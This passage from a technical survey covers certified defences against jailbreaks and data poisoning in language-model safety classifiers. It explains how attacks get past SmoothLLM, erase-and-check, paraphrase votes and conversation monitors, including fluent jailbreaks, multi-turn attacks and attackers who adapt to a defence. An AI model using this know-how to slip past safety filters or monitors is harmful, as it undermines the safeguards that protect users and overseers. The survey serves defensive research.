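In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further and set the factor equal to the overall vote share. They justify this by assuming that the classifier's answer on a copy is roughly independent of whether the copy shows a changed word. For three words at ρ = 0.9 and two labels, this lowers the vote share needed for a certificate from 77.1% to 68.6%.

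The assumption can fail, and an attacker would look for words that make it fail. Suppose 70% of the copies favour refusal, including all of the 27% that show at least one of three key words. If the attacker replaces those words with harmless ones and all of those votes switch, the share for refusal drops to 43% and the decision flips, even though the approximate formula had certified it.

Two other features of CluCERT weaken the proof. First, it fills each blank with a word similar to the original, which it finds with the help of WordNet, a database of synonyms. The proof requires the filled-in word to depend only on the visible words, but looking up a synonym requires the original word, so a changed word can still influence a copy that is meant to hide it. Second, CluCERT starts by having a language model discard unimportant words, and it counts the certified radius on the shortened text.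 Changing one word of the full prompt could alter which words the model keeps, and the certificate doesn't account for that.

Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies per text. The mean radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for the method of Zeng and colleagues in the same tests. In a separate experiment with the open model Vicuna, CluCERT correctly classified 91.0% of the unaltered film-review sentences and 84.3% of the news articles. The radii are best read as estimates of robustness because they are not lower bounds that hold for every classifier.

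### A certificate that assumes the attack is fragile

Some attacks get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request by appending a string of odd characters found by automatic search. Such strings often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this weakness. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends them all to the chatbot. It then checks whether each reply complies and returns one reply from the majority.

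Its certificate assumes that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the added string change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, call this assumption strict and say it rarely holds in practice. In their tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, the attack success rate fell gradually, rather than dropping to zero, as more characters changed.

Suppose an attacker's string takes up 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the attack fails whenever at least 6 of those 100 change. If the system changes 24 of the prompt's characters at random in each copy, an average of 10 changes fall within the string, and at least 6 do in 97.8% of copies. The attack therefore fails on each copy with a probability of at least 97.8%, and a system that takes a majority vote over 11 copies almost never complies.

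Kumarappan and Mehrotra relax the assumption. In their version, the attack may still succeed in a share ε of the copies in which at least *k* characters of the string changed. (This ε is unrelated to the one in average-case stability.) Each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

(1 − ε) · P(at least *k* changes fall within the string).

For ε = 0.05, the guaranteed probability per copy is 92.9% in the example, and a vote over 11 copies still fails less than 0.01% of the time. Once ε exceeds about 0.49, that probability drops below one half, and adding copies weakens the guarantee. This is because the vote, like a vote over seeds, amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy.

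A developer has to estimate ε from known attacks, and an average over attacks can be misleading. Suppose 95% of attack strings always fail after six changes and 5% always survive them. The average ε is then 0.05, and the formula predicts near-perfect protection, but the surviving strings succeed no matter how many copies vote. An attacker who tries many strings will find one of these. The calculation also doesn't cover harmful requests written in ordinary, persuasive language, which may still work with a tenth of their letters wrong.

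### Refusing if any copy looks harmful

A system can get a guarantee against an added suffix without assuming that the attack is fragile. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, in which a safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to a chosen number *d* of tokens. The system refuses if the filter flags any of these versions.

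Suppose the filter flags the weapon request when it has no suffix, and an attacker then adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system refuses the prompt regardless of what the suffix contains. The method doesn't sample randomly, so it needs no confidence bound as long as the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. If the filter catches 95% of a set of harmful requests without suffixes, the system catches at least 95% of the same set when each request has a suffix of at most *d* tokens.

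The rule protects refusals only. An attacker who wants the system to refuse a harmless request only needs to make one version look harmful. False alarms also become more common, because every harmless request goes through the filter several times. With *d* = 20 there are 21 checks, and a 1% false alarm rate per check would add up to 19% if the errors were independent. The versions are so similar that the errors are surely not independent, so a developer would have to measure the real rate.

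The guarantee doesn't cover suffixes longer than *d* or words inserted elsewhere. To cover three extra tokens at any positions in a 50-token prompt, the filter would have to check 20,876 versions of the prompt.

### Which guarantees depend on the attack

The methods differ in what an attacker may do and in what the developer has to take on trust.

| Method | Changes it covers | Further assumption |
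|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on images | Any change smaller than the radius | None |
| Hiding words, with the limit 1 − ρʳ | Any *r* replaced words | None |
| AdaptDel | Any added, removed or replaced words up to the radius | None |
| Hiding words, with the factor set to the vote share | Any *r* replaced words | The changed words matter no more to the vote than other words |
| SmoothLLM | An added string of characters | The attack fails whenever *k* of its characters change |
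| SmoothLLM with ε | An added string of characters | The attack fails in at least 1 − ε of the copies with *k* or more changes |
| Erase-and-check | Any suffix of up to *d* tokens | The filter flags the original request |

The first three are distribution-free, apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample. Erase-and-check likewise makes no assumptions about the suffix's content, and a developer can test its one condition on ordinary harmful requests before any attack occurs. SmoothLLM's conditions concern attacks that may not exist yet, so tests on today's attacks can't show whether those conditions hold.

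Every method in the table guarantees stability only for edits of limited size, so none of them covers a user who rewrites the whole request in new words.

### Verifying one classifier without a vote

One way to avoid counting edits is to work with the classifier's internal activity, where requests with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do this for a single classifier, without averaging. They run 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier, record the list of numbers that reaches its final layer for each text, and draw a many-sided box around all the points. The final layer only converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score, so the lowest score in the box lies at a corner that they can calculate directly. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

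None of the three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained passed, with either one large box or several smaller ones. A failure doesn't reveal a working attack, because the worst corner of a box may not correspond to any possible text. They respond that some of the toxic texts inside the boxes already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070. But a box that contains a misclassified text always fails, so an ordinary test on the same texts would also have found the problem.

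They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share flagged was 90% for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for one built on BERT. These figures are not distribution-free, because they hold only if the fitted distributions describe harmful texts in general. The Llama classifier was the most accurate on test texts, at 98.5%, so a low figure may partly reflect a poorly fitted distribution.

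This kind of verification tests whether the classifier catches harmful content, while smoothing tests only whether its decision stays the same. A successful check would therefore be worth more than a stability certificate within the region it covers. However, the check applies only to the final layer and doesn't limit how far an edited prompt can move a point, so an attacker's rewording could still move a harmful request outside that region.

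## Tests of whether the certificates' conditions hold under real attacks

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check guarantee protection only against attacks of a certain form. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether real attacks have that form, using 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. All were in fluent language and came from more than 40 public sources. They sent the prompts to six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, both with and without defences. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the condition each defence relies on and the pattern they expected if the prompts violated it.

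Five of the defences work on single prompts. SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters in each of ten copies and took a majority vote. Erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end. A fill-in method hid 30% of the words, had the model restore them, and voted over seven copies. Another method voted over seven paraphrases. The last, a perplexity filter, blocked text to which a language model assigned a very low probability. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

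| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Fill-in vote | Paraphrase vote | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
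| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

No defence helped consistently, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. In 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence.

That count probably exaggerates the harm. Four of the models refused every prompt when undefended, so their 20 pairs could only stay the same or get worse. For Granite and Phi-4, four pairs got worse and six got better. Five of the 11 increases occurred with erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which should only add refusals. Those five increases, one of them 11 percentage points, therefore probably come from random variation between runs, labelling errors or how the researchers set up the defences.

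The same noise could explain part of the largest increase, Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for this increase, but with 30 comparisons we'd expect about one result that extreme by chance. The evidence that these defences give little protection against fluent jailbreaks is much stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

### Why every copy carries the attack

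A fluent prompt keeps its meaning when a tenth of its letters are wrong, so it violates SmoothLLM's assumption that attacks are fragile. Erase-and-check works only if the attack is a suffix it can remove. Erasing more text did not lower attack success, which was 13.2% at all three erasure depths, even when the method could erase half of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for prompts whose harmful intent runs through the whole text.

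Paraphrasing has a more basic problem. A good paraphrase keeps a request's meaning so that harmless requests still get useful answers, but it also preserves these attacks because the harm is in their meaning. All seven copies make roughly the same request, and in the audit the votes on each prompt were mostly one-sided. The vote therefore returns the answer the model already tends to give, as a vote over seeds does.

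This explains why a vote might not help, but not why SmoothLLM might make Phi-4 less safe. The researchers suggest that misspellings disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal in a model that was already close to complying. If so, changing more characters should make the problem worse, but they have not tested this.

The audit does not contradict the certificates for methods that hide words and make no assumption about the attack. Those certificates cover only a few changed words, and a long jailbreak differs from a plain harmful request by far more. The fill-in method resembles those methods, but it was never claimed to be certified against jailbreaks.

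The audit also has limits. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the replies, and three people checked only some of its labels. The researchers tested each voting defence with a single setting, so a different number of copies or rate of change might have worked better. They didn't measure how often the defences refused harmless requests. The prompts weren't tailored to any defence, so a determined attacker could probably do better than these figures suggest.

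The sixth defence was a monitor for whole conversations. In 6,000 conversations of four turns each, 42.1% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 75.7% against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts when undefended. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and in 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms were practically useless. There was no comparison without the monitor, but the results show that a model that refuses single prompts can still be vulnerable in longer conversations. The certificates for altered prompts cover only one prompt at a time.

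### Attackers who know the defence

A vote over altered copies of a prompt can work well against one attack and badly against another, even with the same model and the same harmful requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a vote over four copies, each with 10% of its characters changed, on Vicuna 7B, an older model that is easy to attack. Against a fixed suffix of odd characters, the kind of attack SmoothLLM was designed for, the vote cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 5%. Against an automated attacker that knew about the defence and wrote fluent prompts, it cut the rate only from 74% to 65%. The vote also raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 20%.

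On a second model, Llama 2 7B, the vote did not help against the fluent attacker. Prompts optimised against the undefended model succeeded 15% of the time without the vote and 17% with it. Prompts optimised against the vote succeeded 42% of the time without it and 53% with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

A separate guard classifier, the best of the seven safeguards in the study, reduced the first attacker's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A second automated attacker got past it 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts. So a low success rate for one attacker, even a well-informed one, is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop another.

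Adding more copies doesn't seem to help either. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a vote over five summarised copies of each prompt on a model that takes images and text. At least one attack from a suite still succeeded for 81% of the harmful behaviours tested. With ten copies, the figure was 83%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. We'd expect this if most copies still contain the attack.

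Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted curves to the success rates of attacks on Llama 2. The curves level off at about 1.3% when the changed characters are scattered and 4.3% when they form a block. With a block of ten changed characters, the predicted success rate is still about 9.7%. These rates are low because the attacks rarely worked on this model in the first place. The rates also apply only to an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

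A newer method may do better in practice. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) damage each copy of the prompt, repair it by correcting or rewriting the text, and then take a vote over the model's answers. They report strong results even against attackers who know the defence.

Their theorem applies Hoeffding's inequality to votes over altered copies, as it does to votes over seeds. It guarantees that a vote over ten copies refuses at least 95% of the time if the model refuses each copy at least 89% of the time. To show how a defence can reach that level, Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defence alters. The audit's results on fluent prompts suggest that this assumption often fails, since altering those prompts barely changed the chance of refusal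 and may have lowered it for Phi-4. The audit did not include the new method, so its performance on those prompts is unknown, but its guarantee still depends on how the attack responds to changes.

### An image ensemble whose robustness did not last

Research on image classifiers had already shown that tests against standard attacks can be misleading. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of one network. It had no certificate, but it did well on a widely used automated test in which an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues repeated that test and then ran attacks tailored to the defence.

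| Image set | Correct without attack | Correct under the standard test | Correct under tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 89% | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 64% | 48% | 14% |

The defence's randomness and its unusual rule for combining predictions had made it hard for the standard test to find successful attacks. A simple check would have revealed the problem. When the researchers modified the classifier so that a successful attack existed for every image, the original test found one for only 60% of the images.

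Their own first version also contained a mistake, a bug that allowed changes about ten times larger than the defence was meant to withstand. The figures above come from the corrected version. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

Zhang and colleagues say that nearly all defences of this kind have failed against stronger attacks, except those that train the model on attacked images. A certificate from randomized smoothing can't fail in the same way, because its proof covers every change within the radius. That is a good reason to prefer certificates, but it doesn't make a certified system secure.

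### Whether certified means secure

*Position* (2025) argues against treating certificates as security, because major problems remain before certified robustness is useful in real applications. One problem, which it calls "detection without distinction", is that a certificate doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the input, so a wrong answer can be certified as easily as a right one. The paper also objects that the mathematical size of a change may have little to do with what a real attacker can or wants to do.

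*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that altered a photograph so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled it and certified the wrong label with a radius of 0.24. The original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, so someone who took the radius as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong label more than the right one.

Both certificates can still be true. The first guarantees the right label within 0.13 of the original image, and the second guarantees the wrong label within 0.24 of the altered one. The two regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 0.37 apart, nearly three times the first certificate's radius. The attack succeeded by making a change that people would hardly notice but that was much larger than the first certificate covered.

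*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, a 2026 conference paper by Vo, Haq and colleagues, makes such changes harder to see by concentrating them in the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. They attacked a single smoothed classifier, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and a system that removes the noise before classifying. The attack could make all three give altered images large certificates for wrong labels. The system that removes noise was more resistant than the ensemble or the single classifier.

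Vo and colleagues also give the main reply to the critics, that their attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced". Each certificate still holds for changes within its radius. They conclude that developers should be cautious about treating certificates as a sign that a label is right.

The reply is correct, but it helps a safety team only if attackers have a reason to stay within the certified region. That is plausible for planted training examples, because an attacker may control only a few of them and a shard certificate holds up to a set number. It is much less plausible for prompts, since an attacker can write the whole prompt and reword it with almost no effort. A certificate against three changed words therefore rules out one kind of low-effort attack, while one against nine planted examples might rule out everything a given attacker can do.

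### Members that make the same mistakes

A vote improves accuracy most when its members make mistakes on different requests, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

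In a yes-or-no decision there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is whether the members are wrong on the same requests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two members, then *k* members carry about as much information as

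*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6.

The vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made independent errors, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected from independent errors. On a second set of items, the vote was right on 77.7% and the best single model on 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap on legal questions. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

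None of these tasks involves refusals, but ensembles of safety classifiers could well have the same problem, since members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are more alike than models from seven families. Pairing different kinds of classifier, as Anthropic does with its probe and its fine-tuned model, would probably make errors more independent than adding more members of the same kind.

Shared mistakes don't weaken the stability bounds, because the proofs don't require ensemble members to make independent errors. Both the variance-based bound for subbagging and the shard certificates get stronger as members agree more, even on a wrong answer, so the agreement that makes a vote inaccurate on some requests also makes it stable on them.

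The bound applies only to ensembles whose developer drew each model's training data at random from a common set. A panel of nine ready-made models from different companies does not meet this condition, so the bound does not cover it. One widely copied web page could be in the training data of all nine.

To test whether safeguards share failures, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of the seven separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. Excluding the guard classifier, which blocked almost everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent runs of the attack on the undefended model had a similar correlation, 0.62. The difficulty of getting the model to comply with each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, so much of the overlap comes from the requests and the model rather than from similarities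 between the safeguards.

Testing safeguards one at a time also made the whole system look better than it was. When the researchers separately attacked each of the six safeguards other than the guard classifier, 47% of the requests got past all six. When they attacked the six as one system, in which any safeguard could block a request, 57% got through. The combined system also refused 82% of harmless requests, whereas only 56% were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately.

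## What the guarantees cost in models, time and accuracy

The stability limits for subbagging apply to an average over every possible subsample of the training data. No developer can compute that average, because 10,000 labelled requests contain far too many subsamples of 5,000. The developer instead draws *B* subsamples at random and trains one member on each. Soloff and colleagues prove that this adds

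√((2/*B*) · ln(4/δ′))

to the shift that the guarantee allows, and δ′ to the fraction of removals that may exceed it. The developer can choose δ′, but a smaller δ′ makes the first term larger.

The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An average over *B* random members differs from the average over all subsamples by more than *t* with probability at most 2 · exp(−2*Bt*²). The ensembles before and after the removal can differ from their full averages in opposite directions, which adds a shift of up to 2*t*, and the probability that either differs by more than *t* is at most 4 · exp(−2*Bt*²). Setting this last bound equal to δ′ and solving for 2*t* gives the formula.

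| Members | Extra shift allowed at δ′ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 4,800 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useless for an ensemble of 20 members. With about 4,800 members, removing a random training example shifts the score in the running example by more than 0.10 at most 2% of the time. Soloff and colleagues say that matching the ideal guarantee takes about as many members as there are training examples, which they call "typically unrealistic in practice". Their simulations used 10,000 members for data sets of 500 or 1,000 examples.

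Barber's *Algorithmic stability for regression & classification* gives the correction for the average squared shift, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*. The members' scores have a variance of at most 1/4, so two independently drawn ensembles add at most 1/(2*B*) to the average squared shift. With *m* = *n*/2, the removal contributes at most about 1/(4*n*). The two limits are equal at *B* = 2*n*, which grows with the number of examples and is 20,000 members in the running example. With far fewer members, the random draw of subsamples can contribute more to the shift than the removal does.

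These figures are pessimistic for requests on which the members largely agree. If the members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, redrawing 500 subsamples typically shifts the average by only about 0.006. But a developer can't measure that spread on every request an attacker might write.

### What twenty members can guarantee

Shards need no such correction, because removing an example affects only one member. With 20 members, the average score shifts by at most 1/20, or 0.05, even if an attacker chooses the example. This guarantee is stronger than the one 4,800 subbagged members provide.

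| Method | Models to train | Examples per model | Runs per request | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbagging | 4,800 | 5,000 | 4,800 | A random removal shifts the score by more than 0.10 at most 2% of the time |
| Averaging over shards | 20 | 500 | 20 | No removal shifts the score by more than 0.05 |
| Hiding 90% of the words | 1 | 10,000 | 27 or more | If all 27 copies agree, no change to three words flips the decision (0.1% error level) |

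Training on shards also takes little compute, because the 20 members together process each example only as often as a single model would. In the tool-calling experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 members on 50,000 examples in under two hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The 4,800 subbagged members would process 24 million examples between them, which would take up to 40 days at the same speed.

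Randomized smoothing needs only one trained model, but the system has to run it on new randomized copies of the prompt for every request. However, if the system deletes nine tenths of the words, 27 copies contain only about as much text as three full prompts, and the 4,000 copies that AdaptDel used per certificate would contain about as much as 400.

### What members lose by seeing less data

Subbagging's advantage over shards is that each member sees ten times as much data. With shards, the worst-case limit on the score equals the share of the data that each member sees, so halving the limit requires halving that share.

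Averaging can only partly make up for training each member on less data, because it doesn't correct mistakes that most members make for lack of examples. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare kinds of request. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 labelled requests are about biological weapons. A random half of the data contains about 15 of them. A shard of 500 contains 1.5 on average, and about 21% of shards contain none. With only 100 requests per member, about 74% of members see none, so those that did see one can't outvote the rest. Using a pretrained language model should reduce the loss, because its pretraining already covers such weapons to some extent.

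The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Subbagging made the clothing-image classifier more accurate, but smaller shards made the CIFAR-10 ensemble less accurate. The tool-calling results don't show how sharding itself affects a language model's accuracy, because Ghitu and Wicker did not compare their ensemble with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples.

### Running hundreds of models for one answer

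On a single GPU, the 500 members took 150 seconds to produce an answer when they ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Ghitu and Wicker note that running them in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. The proof would still hold, provided that the server's arithmetic gives each unchanged member the same answer as before. Running in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation, because the developer still has to run all 500 members.

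The guarantees also hold when the ensemble members share one copy of a large pretrained model and differ only in their adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the pretrained model unchanged. This is because the guarantees apply to any training procedure, as long as the shared model does not depend on the data that the guarantee covers.

Ghitu and Wicker went further and put adapters only on the last three of the model's 16 layers. This made answers up to 5.9 times faster, presumably because the members could share the computation in the first 13 layers. Running all 500 members in sequence would still take about 25 seconds. Accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median certified radius from 249 changed examples to 163. The proof is still valid, but it covers smaller attacks because the members agreed less often.

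A yes-or-no vote can also stop once its outcome is settled. If refusing takes 11 of 20 votes, the system can stop when 11 members have voted to refuse or 10 to comply. The decision is the same as in a full vote, so it is equally stable. A unanimous ensemble needs only about half of its runs. Computing the exact certified radius still requires every vote.

Generated text needs a round of voting for each token, while a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" needs only one round. To rule out a specific harmful reply, Ghitu and Wicker vote on five tokens at a time, which takes about a fifth as many rounds and gave similar guarantees in their tests.

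### Averaging the weights

All of these shortcuts still involve running many members. A developer could instead average the members' weights and deploy the single model that results. *Stability via resampling* extends the subbagging theorem to averages of this kind. If all the members' lists of weights lie within a distance *R* of some fixed point, removing a random example moves the averaged list by a root mean square distance of at most

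*R* · √(*p* / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *p*))).

For half of 10,000 examples, the limit is about *R*/100. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the limit is the same for a billion weights as for ten.

However, this guarantee covers the weights, not the decisions users see. In a deep network, a small change in the weights can greatly change the output, and the theorem does not limit how much. It also assumes infinitely many ensemble members. With 20, the published correction raises the limit to about 2.4*R*, which rules nothing out because two lists of weights in the allowed region can never be more than 2*R* apart.

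A linear probe is an exception. It multiplies each number in the language model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results, so averaging the weights of 4,800 probes gives exactly the same logit as averaging their logits. The developer can train thousands of probes on random subsamples, merge them into one, and keep the guarantee for the averaged logit. Converting the logit into a score preserves the guarantee, because the score changes by at most a quarter as much as the logit.

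Even unmerged probes take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. By that estimate, 4,800 probes would need less than a quarter of the operations of one such classifier. They trained their probe on scores that a larger fine-tuned classifier had assigned to the training data. If that classifier had trained on the same examples, a single example could influence every probe through those scores, and the proof would fail. Training on ordinary yes-or-no labels would avoid this problem, and they found that it worked about as well.

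### Training one model to imitate the ensemble

A developer can also replace the ensemble with one model through distillation, which trains a new "student" model on the ensemble's answers. The ensemble's stability proofs don't generally apply to the student. Removing one original example may shift the ensemble's answers only slightly, but a slight change in the student's training data can change the student a lot.

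A shard certificate carries over to the student in one case, when every label in the student's training set would survive *k* changes to the original data. The set then stays the same, and training with a fixed seed produces exactly the same student. But among thousands of prompts, some votes will probably be close, and one changed label voids the argument. Leaving out close votes doesn't solve this. If the developer keeps only prompts on which at least 16 of 20 members agree, a single changed vote can still move a prompt into or out of the set.

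Differential privacy carries over to the student more easily. If the ensemble's answers to all the student's prompts are jointly private, and the prompts don't come from the protected data, the student is private too, however it is trained. The privacy loss grows with the number of answers.

There is encouraging evidence that distillation works in practice. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained one teacher model on each of several data sets from different sources. Their simplest rule for choosing the next token takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each candidate, then rescales the results. This suppresses habits that only one teacher has. They used such rules to rewrite the training replies, then trained a student model on the rewritten replies.

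In one test, two teachers had learned to end replies with a joke, but each also began them with its own odd prefix. The combined teachers ended 305 of 320 replies with a joke and the student 301, and neither used a prefix. In another test, up to three of four teachers had trained on bad medical advice. The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of test replies and kept the useful skill that all four teachers had learned. Averaging the teachers' adapter weights also kept the useful skill but preserved more of the unwanted behaviour, so it seems a poor substitute for combining outputs.

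These results are average rates of behaviour, and a student can match the ensemble's average yet still flip its decision on particular requests. Narang and colleagues did not retrain the student after removing single examples. The student also trains on prompts from every source, so a malicious source still influences its data. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several sources could manufacture agreement, and they did not test sources that adapt to the rule.

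### What deployed safeguards do instead

Deployed systems combine a few different classifiers, mainly to catch more attacks with less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the company's pairing of a probe with a fine-tuned classifier an ensemble, and reports that it adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Running 20 copies of a safeguard that uses as much computation as the first version would add about 470%.

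The same document reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' paper reports a smaller drop of about a third, from 0.073% of production traffic with their own implementation of the previous design to 0.050% with the new system.

Cunningham and colleagues claim no stability guarantee. Their evidence is that red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of the attacks got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about skilled attackers who write prompts, but it does not show what would happen if someone altered a training example. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

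More systems are using probes that need little compute to screen traffic for a more compute-intensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses several of them and cites evidence that they keep most of that classifier's performance while using little more compute than a probe alone. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a monitor that adds one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperforms a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%. Anthropic recommends testing the monitor against attackers who adapt to it before relying on that result.

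Screening saves money but adds another threshold at which decisions can flip. Suppose an exchange's probe score is just below the escalation threshold, and the second classifier would have judged the exchange clearly harmful. The system allows it, but if the score were slightly higher, the system would run the second classifier and refuse.

Screening could also reduce the computation a certified vote needs. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so replacing the second classifier with an ensemble of 20 classifiers trained on shards would take an average of 1.1 classifier runs per exchange, about the same as running one classifier on everything. The certificate would cover only exchanges that reach the vote, so the probe would need its own guarantee.
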